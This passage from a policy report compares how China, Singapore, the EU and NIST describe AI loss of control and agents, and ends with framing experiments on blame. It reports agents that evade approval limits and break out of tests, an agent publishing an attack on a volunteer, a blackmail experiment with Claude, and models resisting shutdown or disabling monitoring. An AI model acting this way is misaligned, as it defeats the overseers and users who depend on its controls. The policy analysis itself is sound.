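- derivative risks, which are wider effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies

The third category, new in 2025, covers much of what people ordinarily mean by "systemic risk". Officials are then supposed to grade each risk on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to how intelligent the AI is, how widely people use it and in what setting.

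Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes the drafters' warning that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, gather outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control. Jiang discusses this loss of control alongside derivative risks such as job losses and emotional dependence on chatbots, whereas the International AI Safety Report lists it under malfunctions. The difference could affect who seems responsible, because people would ask which model malfunctioned and who trained it, while a derivative risk seems to arise from AI in general.

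The proposed remedies are more specific. Under them, people would keep the final decision at critical stages, and developers would build in "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, counts more than 30 measures for the stages of an AI system's life, including a way to return to an earlier version during development.

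A circuit breaker works only if somebody can reach every running copy of a model. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. A developer can switch off its own servers, but not the copies other people have downloaded. The State Council encourages developers to publish weights and suggests that universities give course credit for open-source work. Framework 2.0 addresses open models, and Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. They find its remedy unsatisfying because it only recommends better assessment of how a model's flaws spread to systems built on it.

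None of these measures is compulsory. In Geopolitechs' translation, the CAC's announcement calls Framework 2.0 a "technical document". Sheehan and Singer compare it to NIST's voluntary risk framework in the United States, but expect China to turn its version into standards and regulation much faster.

### Two meanings of 失控

The Chinese term for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), is an everyday word that also describes a skidding car. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual glossary from Tsinghua University's CISS, found no definition of the term for AI in the Chinese literature. It distinguishes two senses: a thing fails to operate according to set rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to operate and manage it. The first is close to misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, and only the second resembles loss of control as the International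 AI Safety Report uses the term.

Official texts use 失控 ("loss of control") for both and for other things. Framework 2.0, for example, includes a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The danger is that terrorists might learn to make these weapons, perhaps from a model that follows its instructions, so it is a form of misuse. Anyone who counted uses of 失控 in Chinese policy would include this risk with the warnings about runaway AI and overestimate the attention to misalignment.

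In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) used "loss of control" in a third sense. Its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026) lists behavioural loss of control (行为失控), privacy leaks and unauthorised actions among the risks of AI agents, and attributes all of them to agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions. The term seems to mean that an agent does things it shouldn't, like the booking agent that deletes emails. This is a more modest risk than AI struggling with humanity for control, and a regulator could test for it far more easily.

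### Rules for agents and human-like companions

The CAC's answers accompanied China's first national policy on AI agents, which the CAC issued with the state planning agency and the industry ministry on 8 May 2026. The policy defines agents as intelligent systems that can autonomously perceive, remember, decide, interact and act. It also calls them an important form of AI "products and services" (产品及服务), in the bilingual text published by Sinocism, a newsletter on China. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) gives nearly the same wording in English. According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the policy treats agents as future digital infrastructure, because it includes plans for an "intelligent internet" on which agents would have registered identities, find one another and make payments. The policy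 thus combines the agent, product and infrastructure classifications.

The Chinese name also emphasises independence more than the English one does. *How China talks about 'agentic AI'*, from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, distinguishes terms built on 代理 (*daili*), a delegate who acts for someone, from 智能体 (*zhinengti*), an "intelligent entity". The May policy uses 智能体, but its drafters still made the question of who authorised an agent's actions central, which suggests that the name did not determine the rules.

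The drafters want developers to distinguish decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's permission, and those that an agent may make alone. They say users should always keep the right to know what an agent does and the final say over it. The household assistant that cancelled the home insurance to save money would fairly clearly have needed the user's permission. The drafters also call for tools that can detect, block and reverse an agent's improper behaviour.

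How strictly officials enforce this will depend on the setting. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and other regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and apply filing, testing and recalls. Geopolitechs expects this group to include finance, medicine and government services. For everyday entertainment and office work, the policy relies on companies' own assessments and reports, platform rules, and industry self-regulation, so the household assistant would probably face no official test.

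For sensitive sectors, the policy could make an agent's misbehaviour a governed risk, since it mentions an authority, a trigger and powers to act. But "implementation opinions" (实施意见) mostly direct officials, so companies will have firm duties only where existing law provides them or regulators issue detailed rules. Those rules may come, because the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster progress on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The briefing also reports that, about two weeks before the agent policy, a government office blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, the maker of a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. As with the American export controls on Anthropic's models that June, officials had binding powers to control an AI system as a strategic asset, but not yet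 to govern its behaviour.

Emotional dependence on AI shows how quickly China can regulate a risk after naming it. In the AI Plus opinions of August 2025, the State Council encouraged companionship apps and praised AI's ability to provide emotional comfort. A month later, Framework 2.0 listed emotional dependence as a risk. In December the CAC published draft rules for human-like AI services, which would have required reminders after two hours of continuous use and a human to take over if a user mentioned suicide. China has since banned AI partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

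Loss of control has been in the official frameworks since the first edition in 2024, longer than it took to write these rules, but has led to no comparable duty. One plausible reason is that an AI partner is a public-facing service whose conversations the CAC already supervises, whereas a model that evades its developer's monitoring may have no public users. Another is that parents complain about chatbots, while few people have encountered an AI that is out of control. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, but it suggests that China turns a risk into a duty faster when the risk fits a unit it already regulates.

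### Preparation for binding standards, or diplomacy

Sheehan and Singer see Framework 2.0 mainly as a roadmap for domestic standards, and they have good evidence. Four months after the first edition, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of the standards on labelling AI content are now in force. Ten days after the second edition, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. It also launched Framework 2.0 at China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, rather than at the United Nations the following week.

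The committee has since paid more attention to agents and loss of control. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, it created a working group on AI safety after the OpenClaw assistant prompted several agencies to issue warnings. It also made agent safety one of six priorities for 2026. Concordia AI describes a report that proposes eight standards on agents, six of them for the next year or two. The report is mostly about data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one agent to another, but it also covers limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

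The third edition of TC260's framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), appeared on 14 September 2026. Its preface describes AI as moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks. The framework says that AI already shows signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. The edition published a year earlier had treated sudden leaps in intelligence as a future possibility. The new edition has a separate appendix on managing agent risks, which takes up about nine of the Chinese version's 48 pages. Even so, its principles name the promotion of AI innovation as the "first priority" (第一要务).

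One reason to read the frameworks as diplomacy is their stated purpose. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) presents the series as carrying out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a proposal for international rules, and TC260 publishes an official English translation with each edition. President Xi Jinping used the same language at the World AI Conference in July 2026, calling on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute that wants an international agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development, takes such statements as a sign that China would cooperate. But they are also easy to make, and they present China as a responsible power while Washington rejects robust regulation.

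Domestic priorities give some support to this sceptical view. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged loss of control but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think Western loss-of-control scenarios assume an AI with unlimited resources and permissions, when people can limit its computing power, spending and access. Those limits are sensible, but developers can fail to enforce them, as the break-ins by OpenAI's agents showed.

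The two readings are compatible, but the evidence for the roadmap is stronger for the frameworks as a whole than for loss of control in particular. The standards already in force cover labelling, and they gained legal force because the CAC had a labelling regulation to attach them to. Chinese law distinguishes mandatory standards from recommended ones, so companies may be free to ignore even a finished standard on agents. The warning is not purely for foreigners. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* reports that Zheng Nanning, an AI expert who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, warned in July that self-improving AI could escape control.

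Companies' voluntary commitments do not fill the gap. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, was missing from a second round of safety commitments in 2025, and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled an earlier set of international commitments. The article notes that compliance was also patchy elsewhere.

Chinese officials list loss of control as a risk, and they have given it more and more prominence since 2024. No Chinese rule yet requires developers in general to test for it or prevent it, as the EU requires of providers of the most capable models. But China could add such a duty more easily than Britain or the United States, because its regulators already examine public chatbots before release. The CAC could ask companies to show that a model doesn't disable its monitoring, as well as showing that it refuses forbidden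 questions. The examination would still not cover a model that a company keeps for its own researchers, because the Interim Measures apply only to public services.

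## Official documents about AI agents

China's agent policy of May 2026 is largely about who authorised an agent's actions. Officials in Singapore, Brussels and Washington have also written about agents. These documents show that calling AI an agent sometimes leads a government to consider misalignment, but "agent" has two meanings, and most official texts use the one less related to misalignment.

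### Two meanings of "agent"

In law and business, an agent is a delegate. An estate agent sells a house for its owner within limits the owner sets. Officials who think of an AI agent this way ask whom it acts for, how it proves this, what it may do, which data it can access and who is liable for its mistakes. In AI research, an agent is a system that pursues goals, and the main worry is that it might pursue an aim nobody gave it.

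Suppose a furniture company uses an AI agent to pay suppliers and requires a manager's approval for any payment above €2,000. The agent could fail as a delegate by paying a €9,000 bill without approval, or by following a fraudulent instruction hidden in an invoice. Suppose instead that its developers rewarded it during training for clearing invoices quickly, and it learned that waiting for managers is slow. It splits the €9,000 bill into five payments of €1,800. Each payment comes from the right agent, with the right credentials, and is below the limit, so a check of identity and permissions would pass all five even though the agent has avoided the manager's approval.

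The two meanings of "agent", a delegate and something with its own aims, overlap because human delegates also have their own aims, and the law has long required them to be loyal. That duty works partly because a disloyal delegate, such as an estate agent, can lose money and reputation, whereas someone else has to bear the loss for an AI agent.

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, proposes using five levels of autonomy to decide who is liable for an AI agent's actions. At the lowest two, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user remains mostly liable. At higher levels, responsibility moves towards the developer as the user loses control. This approach is modelled on Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which the person in a self-driving car is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself.

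Interface also discusses agents that misread what their users want. A court would have to ask whether the user should have written clearer instructions or the developer should have made the agent better at handling unclear ones. The furniture company's instructions were clear enough, so the developer would probably bear much of the blame under this scheme. Thinking of agents as delegates can therefore give developers a reason to prevent misalignment, but only through lawsuits after somebody has lost money.

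### Singapore's framework for companies that use agents

Singapore has written some of the most detailed official advice on agents. Its minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, launched a framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents the framework as the world's first comprehensive guide for enterprises that deploy agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government body that drafted the framework, revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies.

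The revised edition of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent. It describes agents as usually having some independence in planning, deciding and acting over several steps "to achieve a user-defined goal". This is the delegate meaning, because the goal comes from the user. The description does not obviously cover an aim that the agent picked up in training.

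IMDA lists five kinds of harm:

- erroneous actions, such as booking a medical appointment for the wrong date
- unauthorised actions
- biased or unfair actions
- data breaches
- disruption to connected systems, such as deleting a company's working software

The list sorts harms by their result, so it can include misaligned behaviour without specifying the cause. An agent that deletes software has disrupted a system, whether a criminal tricked it or it learned to do so in training. The five split payments are harder to classify because the agent had permission to make each one.

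The revised edition does use the word "misalignment", in the phrase "semantic misalignment", which means that the agent has misunderstood what the user wants. The furniture company's agent has a different problem, because it understood the approval rule well enough to avoid it. The shared word is therefore misleading, as it is in Herrera's "structural misalignment".

In May IMDA also expanded its discussion of agents that work together. A customer service agent might offer refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks them to protect revenue. Pricing agents at rival companies might watch one another's prices and settle on higher ones, although nobody told them to collude. IMDA calls these risks "systemic", mostly because they arise in a system of several agents, but collusion across a whole market would also be systemic in the ordinary sense. The pricing example is also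 one of the few in the framework where agents collectively do something no user requested.

The recommended measures mostly resemble those for a new employee with access to the company's accounts. According to IMDA's January edition, each agent should have its own identity, which the company may need to tie to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. People should approve actions that are irreversible, high-stakes or unusual for the agent. The May edition also suggests monitoring how often people overrule an agent and how long they take to respond, because someone who approves every request almost immediately is probably not reading them.

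One of IMDA's case studies describes how Dayos, a Singapore software company, applied this when it introduced an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos first scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30 per cent, it finds the likely cause and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

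Limits like these are useful against misaligned agents because they don't depend on knowing why an agent misbehaves. If the Dayos agent cannot change security settings, it matters little whether its goals would lead it to try. IMDA also advises companies that use the OpenClaw assistant to enforce human approval through the surrounding software where possible, since an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that is only in its written instructions. For example, the furniture company could have its payment software total the agent's weekly payments to each supplier.

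But somebody has to think of that trick first. The framework is for companies that deploy agents, and they can rarely find out whether training has given a model a general tendency to look for ways around approval. The developer is better placed to test for that. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is also voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A furniture maker in Singapore might have to compensate a customer for its agent's actions, but the framework does not require it to follow IMDA's advice beforehand.

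### The European Commission's answer on the AI Act

The EU already has binding rules in its AI Act, and the European Commission says they cover agents. On the Act's help site, the Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes an agent as something that takes in information from its environment and acts in ways that may affect that environment. This description mentions neither a user nor a goal, so it fits a system that acts for a user and a system with its own aims equally well. The Commission adds that agents are not a separate legal category and that the Act's existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents".

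The Commission lists largely the same duties that Aerdts described to the Dutch parliament: transparency rules (which have applied since August 2026), the high-risk requirements for some uses, and the rules on systemic risk for the underlying model. It also highlights the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which may require safeguards in an agent's design.

Of the rules the European Commission describes, those for models are the ones that cover misalignment. The Commission explains that providers managing systemic risk, as the AI Act defines it, must consider a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. Those duties would apply even if nobody called the model an agent.

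In *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a legal analysis for companies that provide agents, Nannini, Smith and colleagues support the Commission's reading of the definitions. They argue that lawmakers deliberately left out the word "agent" because a definition tied to one technical design would soon have needed updating. They also find that the typical features of an agent meet every element of the Act's definition of an AI system, including outputs that influence physical or virtual environments.

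On their account, an agent's legal duties depend on the field it works in, what it does to other systems and whose rights it affects. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk. A coding agent built on the same model mainly has transparency duties, and may also come under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act if its code goes into connected products. An accounting agent is high-risk only if it assesses people's creditworthiness. The furniture company's agent pays suppliers, so it would fall outside the high-risk rules regardless of how it avoided its manager.

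Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. A provider that can't reconstruct what changed can't tell whether the change counts as a substantial modification. Once the high-risk duties apply, companies could not lawfully sell such an agent for recruitment. This would be a stricter result than most laws on misaligned AI achieve, although someone would have to notice the drift before the rule could be enforced.

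The analysis is less consistent about agents with aims of their own. It warns that reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding results, may teach an agent to evade oversight, and it recommends enforcing permissions outside the model. Yet a footnote dismisses a system that changes its own goals without outside control as "the domain of science fiction". These positions are compatible, because an agent can acquire a bad aim in training and never change it. But a compliance officer who relied only on the footnote might not check for this more ordinary problem.

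### Gardhouse and Oueslati's reply

Gardhouse and Oueslati, who also co-wrote *Regulating AI Agents*, think the Commission's answer leaves out too much. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) accepts that the Act applies to agents in principle but argues that it falls short in practice. It describes an OpenClaw agent that offered a contribution to a software project in February 2026. When a volunteer turned the contribution down, the agent wrote and published an article attacking the volunteer. Two months earlier, Amazon's coding agent Kiro had deleted a live system and caused a 13-hour regional outage.

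Their objections concern the content of the duties. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which assumes that someone can tell a correct output from an incorrect one. But an agent that distributes housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and there may be no single correct answer. The Act's robustness requirement mostly concerns technical backups, whereas an agent's objectives may shift gradually over months of use.

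Human oversight has a similar problem. Article 14 requires a way to stop a high-risk system, on the assumption that stopping it makes everything safe. If someone stopped the furniture company's agent after its third payment, €5,400 would already have left the account. Agents that place orders or trade may have no safe state to return to. Gardhouse and Oueslati would therefore rely more on automated logging and the detection of unusual behaviour than on a person's attention.

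They also criticise the gap between models and systems that Carey called a blind spot. The law leaves model providers unsure what they must do to reduce the risk of losing control of an agent, or whether they are responsible for harm that arises only from several agents interacting.

The Commission and its critics disagree less than the two titles suggest. The Commission claims that its definitions cover agents, and its critics agree but ask for technical standards and guidance from the AI Office. They do not propose a new legal category. The Commission calls its views "only preliminary" and has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety of agents. Its answer lists the parts of the Code that deal with autonomy, but a provider can't learn from them how much protection against loss of control is enough. In Europe, then, the lack of a legal category for agents matters less than the vagueness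 of the duties that already apply to them.

### NIST's work on agents

NIST, the American standards agency, has used both meanings. In January 2026 it asked companies and researchers how to make agents secure. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative model together with software that gives it tools for "a range of discretionary actions". It then separates three sources of risk:

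- attackers who feed the model harmful data, for instance instructions hidden in a web page
- models in which someone has deliberately planted a hidden weakness
- models that nobody has tampered with but that still threaten security, perhaps because they exploit loopholes in their goals or "pursue misaligned objectives"

The third item describes misalignment in the AI safety sense more clearly than either Singapore's framework or the Commission's answer. NIST treats misalignment as a security problem, meaning a threat to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. This approach suits an agent that deletes records or copies private files, but it is less suited to one that tells users whatever they want to hear, because no data has leaked and every system is still running.

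Responses to the Request for Information were mostly about extending familiar security practice. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement that agents pose new threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that existing cybersecurity methods need adapting. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* finds that the most common request, from Amazon and Microsoft among others, was to add guidance on agents to existing frameworks rather than create a new regime. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, cited research on models that resist being shut down and argued that solving these deeper problems would make businesses more willing to adopt agents.

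Much of NIST's later work treats agents as delegates. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) aims for agents that "function securely on behalf of users" and work smoothly with other software. NIST plans voluntary guidelines, shared technical protocols, and research on how agents can prove their identity. NIST staff then began a series of articles on identity with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), followed by *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and the defences against them. All this is useful, and good identity records would help investigators find out which agent sent the five payments. But the classification of attacks doesn't apply to the furniture company's case, which involved no attacker.

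The exception is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October, which deals with agents that misbehave during training and testing. Following President Trump's order on terminology, it calls them "SI agents". It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the actions. This excludes misuse and hacking, so the definition covers almost only the second meaning of "agent".

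The definition has two other strengths. It includes implicit policies, so splitting a bill to avoid a manager could count if the sums were significant. It also doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. The intrusion at RubyGems would fit the definition fairly easily, though it may have fallen outside both the European and the Californian reporting rules.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend ten practices. Developers should watch for unexpected activity and check that the monitoring itself works. After an incident, they should keep the evidence, shut the activity down, make sure the containment holds before restarting the agent, and tell the government and anyone affected. The advice is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) describes it as especially relevant to unreleased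 models and those with reduced safeguards. European lawyers still dispute how far the AI Act covers models before release.

All ten practices are voluntary, however, and no agency checks whether developers follow them, so they do not govern the control incident even though it is carefully defined. NIST had already mentioned misaligned objectives in January, but the three agencies issued detailed advice only after AI agents had broken out of tests that summer. NIST was using the word "agent" throughout, so the incidents probably did more than the word to prompt the advice.

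### AI as a fourth societal actor

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026), by Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, goes well beyond calling AI an agent. It proposes treating certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. The title refers to this actor going unnoticed while people debate rules for AI as a tool.

The paper argues that policymakers are caught in an "analogy trap". They compare AI to a product, a platform or infrastructure because each comparison comes with familiar laws, but each also hides something about AI, and together they produce conflicting rules. The paper compares this with cryptocurrency in the United States, where the tax authority treats Bitcoin as property and another regulator treats it as a commodity. The paper also repeats the common criticism that product rules apply too late in development, and adds that rights-based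 rules deal with harm to one person at a time and may miss how AI changes public debate.

AI systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and select the information people see, often with little human involvement. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues base their argument on these functions, without claiming that AI is conscious or deserves legal personhood. They therefore examine how five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) move among the four actors. They propose dividing power among several institutions that check one another, an idea borrowed from constitutional law.

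This proposal is better suited to systemic risk in the ordinary sense than to misalignment. If one company's model selects the news for half a country, power is concentrated even if the model does exactly what its developers intended. The authors say they want to move the question from how to control a risky technology to how to design institutions that can accommodate it. Someone still has to find out whether a given model evades its monitors, and a map of power in society helps little with that.

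A more serious objection is that if an AI system is classed as an actor, its developer could avoid responsibility by presenting a harmful decision as the system's own. The comparison with companies doesn't answer this objection. The law treats companies as actors too, but they have money to pay damages and directors who answer for them, and an AI model has neither. California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously, which suggests that its lawmakers took the danger seriously. Experiments could test whether ordinary people shift blame in this way.

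In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Osmond and Jego compare 11 policy frameworks with developers' own technical documents. They make a related criticism of official definitions, objecting to language that makes software sound like a thinking person. Britain's data protection regulator, for example, warns that an agent's purposes may be too wide. Osmond and Jego reply that an agent's instructions and the tools it can use limit its purpose, so if it reads data it doesn't need, a developer failed to restrict its access. They argue that regulators should examine instructions, permissions and containment, because people control those.

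Their advice is good, but the argument behind it goes too far. They dismiss warnings about self-copying models as anthropomorphic, arguing that a model can only write code that a badly secured computer might then run. That is a fair description of how a model would copy itself, but the copy would still exist. Instructions and tools also don't fully determine what an agent does. The furniture company's agent had a clear instruction and a limited tool, but its behavior also depended on its training.

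Officials can take account of such aims without treating AI as a member of society. In their October advice, the three American agencies describe what an agent did without being told to, and address every recommendation to the organisation that runs it. If lawmakers made those recommendations compulsory, the agent's independence would be the reason for the company's duty, so the company could hardly use it as an excuse.

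## Experiments on whether wording changes judgements about AI

If describing AI as an agent protects its developer from blame, people who read such a description should hold the developer less responsible when something goes wrong. Psychologists and political scientists have tested this and several related ideas by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same subject and comparing their answers. In most of these experiments, new facts changed opinions more reliably than different wording.

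Researchers distinguish two kinds of framing. In **equivalence framing**, everyone gets the same facts in different words, as in the experiment Entman cited, which described the same outcomes as lives saved or as deaths. In **emphasis framing**, each group gets different facts about the same subject. One group might read a true account of the jobs a data centre brings, and another a true account of the electricity it uses. Equivalence effects are more surprising because readers have learned nothing that would justify changing their minds, whereas emphasis effects may just be ordinary learning.

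Government classifications of AI can change only the name, as President Trump's "Super Intelligence" order did, or they can also emphasise particular facts. A strategy that treats AI as infrastructure usually includes facts about chips, electricity and foreign suppliers. Experiments on emphasis are therefore the better comparison for most national strategies.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known evidence that a metaphor can change policy preferences is about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. The crime figures were identical for all students, but half read a version that described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and half read one that described it as a virus infecting the city. Asked what Addison should do, 74 per cent of the beast group proposed enforcement,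 such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 per cent of the virus group. The others mostly wanted social reforms, such as better schools.

In a second experiment, the two reports differed by a single word, and the gap was almost as large (71 against 54 per cent). When asked what had affected their answer, only 3 per cent of the students in the first experiment named the metaphor, and most pointed to the statistics.

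Thibodeau and Boroditsky also found that thinking of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a neutral report made no difference, so the word had to describe crime to have an effect. When the metaphor came in the first sentence, 40 per cent of people who read that crime was a beast and 22 per cent of those who read that it was a virus chose to investigate the police or prisons rather than schools or the economy. The difference disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence. They concluded that people use an early metaphor to organise what they read next. If the same is true of policy documents, the Dutch government's description of AI as a system technology could have more effect in the first sentence of its strategy, where it appears, than it would on the last page.

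Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, reported that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of solutions instead of writing their own. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, followed up this version and did not find the effect. They added a neutral report that called crime a "problem". They also removed other phrases in the original report, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", from half the reports, because these phrases suited both metaphors and might have reinforced them.

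Steen and colleagues ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people. The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of them. In the largest, each person was scored from 0 to 2 for how many of their two favourite measures involved enforcement. The averages were 1.05 for the beast metaphor, 1.09 for the virus metaphor and 1.10 for the neutral word "problem". This null result is informative because the researchers had calculated that they needed at least 967 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a small effect.

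People in the first two experiments favoured enforcement more after reading the report, whichever version they read. Steen and colleagues suggest that reading about crime has this effect. That is plausible, but they asked about the country's ten top cities before the report and about the city in the report afterwards, so the change of city may explain some of the shift.

In their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) reported that public opinion about crime had shifted, and that the metaphors still influenced people in two new experiments. They stressed the need for up-to-date measures of opinion and carefully controlled materials. This is a fair defence, especially since Steen and his co-authors did not repeat the 2011 experiments, in which people wrote their own solutions. But if the effect depends on current opinion and the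 exact list of answers, it is risky to assume that a metaphor for AI steers a government.

### Blame for a harmful chatbot

There is firmer evidence that grammar affects how people assign blame for accidents. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an earlier experiment about a restaurant fire. People blamed a woman more if they read that she "toppled the candle" than if they read that "the candle toppled", and other researchers later replicated this result. Technology companies often make the AI the subject of the sentence, as when Google wrote that Gemini can "understand" and "explain" code. Petersen and Almor wanted to know whether such language moves blame from the company to the AI.

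In one experiment, 122 students in South Carolina read a story about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. In the story, several people went to hospital and one died. In the agent version, the chatbot "tried to provide" accurate advice and "made an error". In the instrument version, a company had designed the chatbot to give accurate advice, and a dangerous recommendation "was generated" by it. The students rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, on a scale up to 100.

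The average ratings hardly differed. The AI received 49.9 in the agent version and 49.1 in the instrument version, while the company received 72.1 and 69.3. Students who read the agent version therefore blamed the company very slightly more, the opposite of what critics of agent language fear.

Petersen and Almor considered these averages uninformative because many students had chosen 0, 50 or 100. They instead used statistical models for ranked data that included each student's self-rated experience with AI. In these models, students with little experience blamed the AI more in the agent version (p = 0.032), while more experienced students did not. Petersen and Almor also report that students in general blamed the company less in the agent version. They conclude that agent language is dangerous because it can lead even experienced people to excuse AI companies.

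The result for the company is not secure enough to support that conclusion. Petersen and Almor report a z-score of −2.01, meaning the estimate is about two standard errors from zero, and a p-value of 0.036. The usual two-sided p-value for that z-score is about 0.044. Both are below the conventional limit of 0.05, and the discrepancy may just be a slip, but the evidence is a little weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

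The signs of the estimates are a bigger problem. The estimate for the wording is negative, and the estimate for how experience changes the wording's effect is positive (z = 2.42). Opposite signs normally mean that an effect shrinks or reverses as experience grows, yet Petersen and Almor report that the effect was stronger among experienced students. If they coded the two versions as they seem to have for blame of the AI, the agent version made the least experienced students blame the company more and the more experienced students blame it less. That would also explain why the averages were so close.

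"Experienced" is again a relative term, since half the students rated their experience at 10 or below out of 100. Experience also made a larger difference than wording. The least experienced quarter of the students gave the AI an average of 60 for responsibility, and the most experienced quarter gave it 34. The two stories were not perfectly equivalent, because only the agent version stated outright that the chatbot had made an error.

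A bolder description may have a clearer effect. In an experiment in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, people who read about an AI artist held the AI more responsible for a picture than did people who read about a tool used by a human artist. But a person who blames an AI more does not necessarily blame its maker less. Petersen and Almor's students could have given both the chatbot and the company a score of 100, much as a court can hold both a driver and a car manufacturer liable.

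### Human-like language and loss of control

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a much larger test, which also asked about loss of control. They analysed answers from 815 Americans without a background in computer science, each of whom read seven or eight pages of articles about AI. Two sets of articles covered large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two covered recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. For each technology, one set used human-like language and the other avoided it. For example, one version had the wording that nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other had "the mechanisms behind them".

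A fifth group, of 97 people, read articles about the dangers of AI, including Anthropic's account of an experiment in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Everyone answered questions before and after reading. They also read short stories about harm involving AI and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible each was. Ranking the AI higher meant ranking another party lower, a trade-off that Petersen and Almor's experiment did not impose.

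Hou and her co-authors measured the evidence with Bayes factors. An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect, but it can't distinguish between good evidence that there is none and too little data. A Bayes factor compares the two possibilities directly:

BF₀₁ = probability of the data if wording has no effect ÷ probability of the data if it has some effect.

A value of 7 means that the results are seven times as probable if wording has no effect. Hou and colleagues count anything above 3 as moderate evidence for no effect and anything between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. Their main results for human-like language, compared with plain language, were:

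| Judgement | Both technologies | Language models only | Recommendation systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People may lose control of AI | 7.14 | 1.94 | 4.88 |
| Responsibility of the AI | 7.32 | 2.82 | 4.33 |
| Responsibility of the developer or deployer | 6.36 | 4.91 | 3.63 |
| Responsibility of the user | 6.67 | 2.64 | 1.55 |
| Safety testing works | 7.96 | 3.08 | 6.09 |
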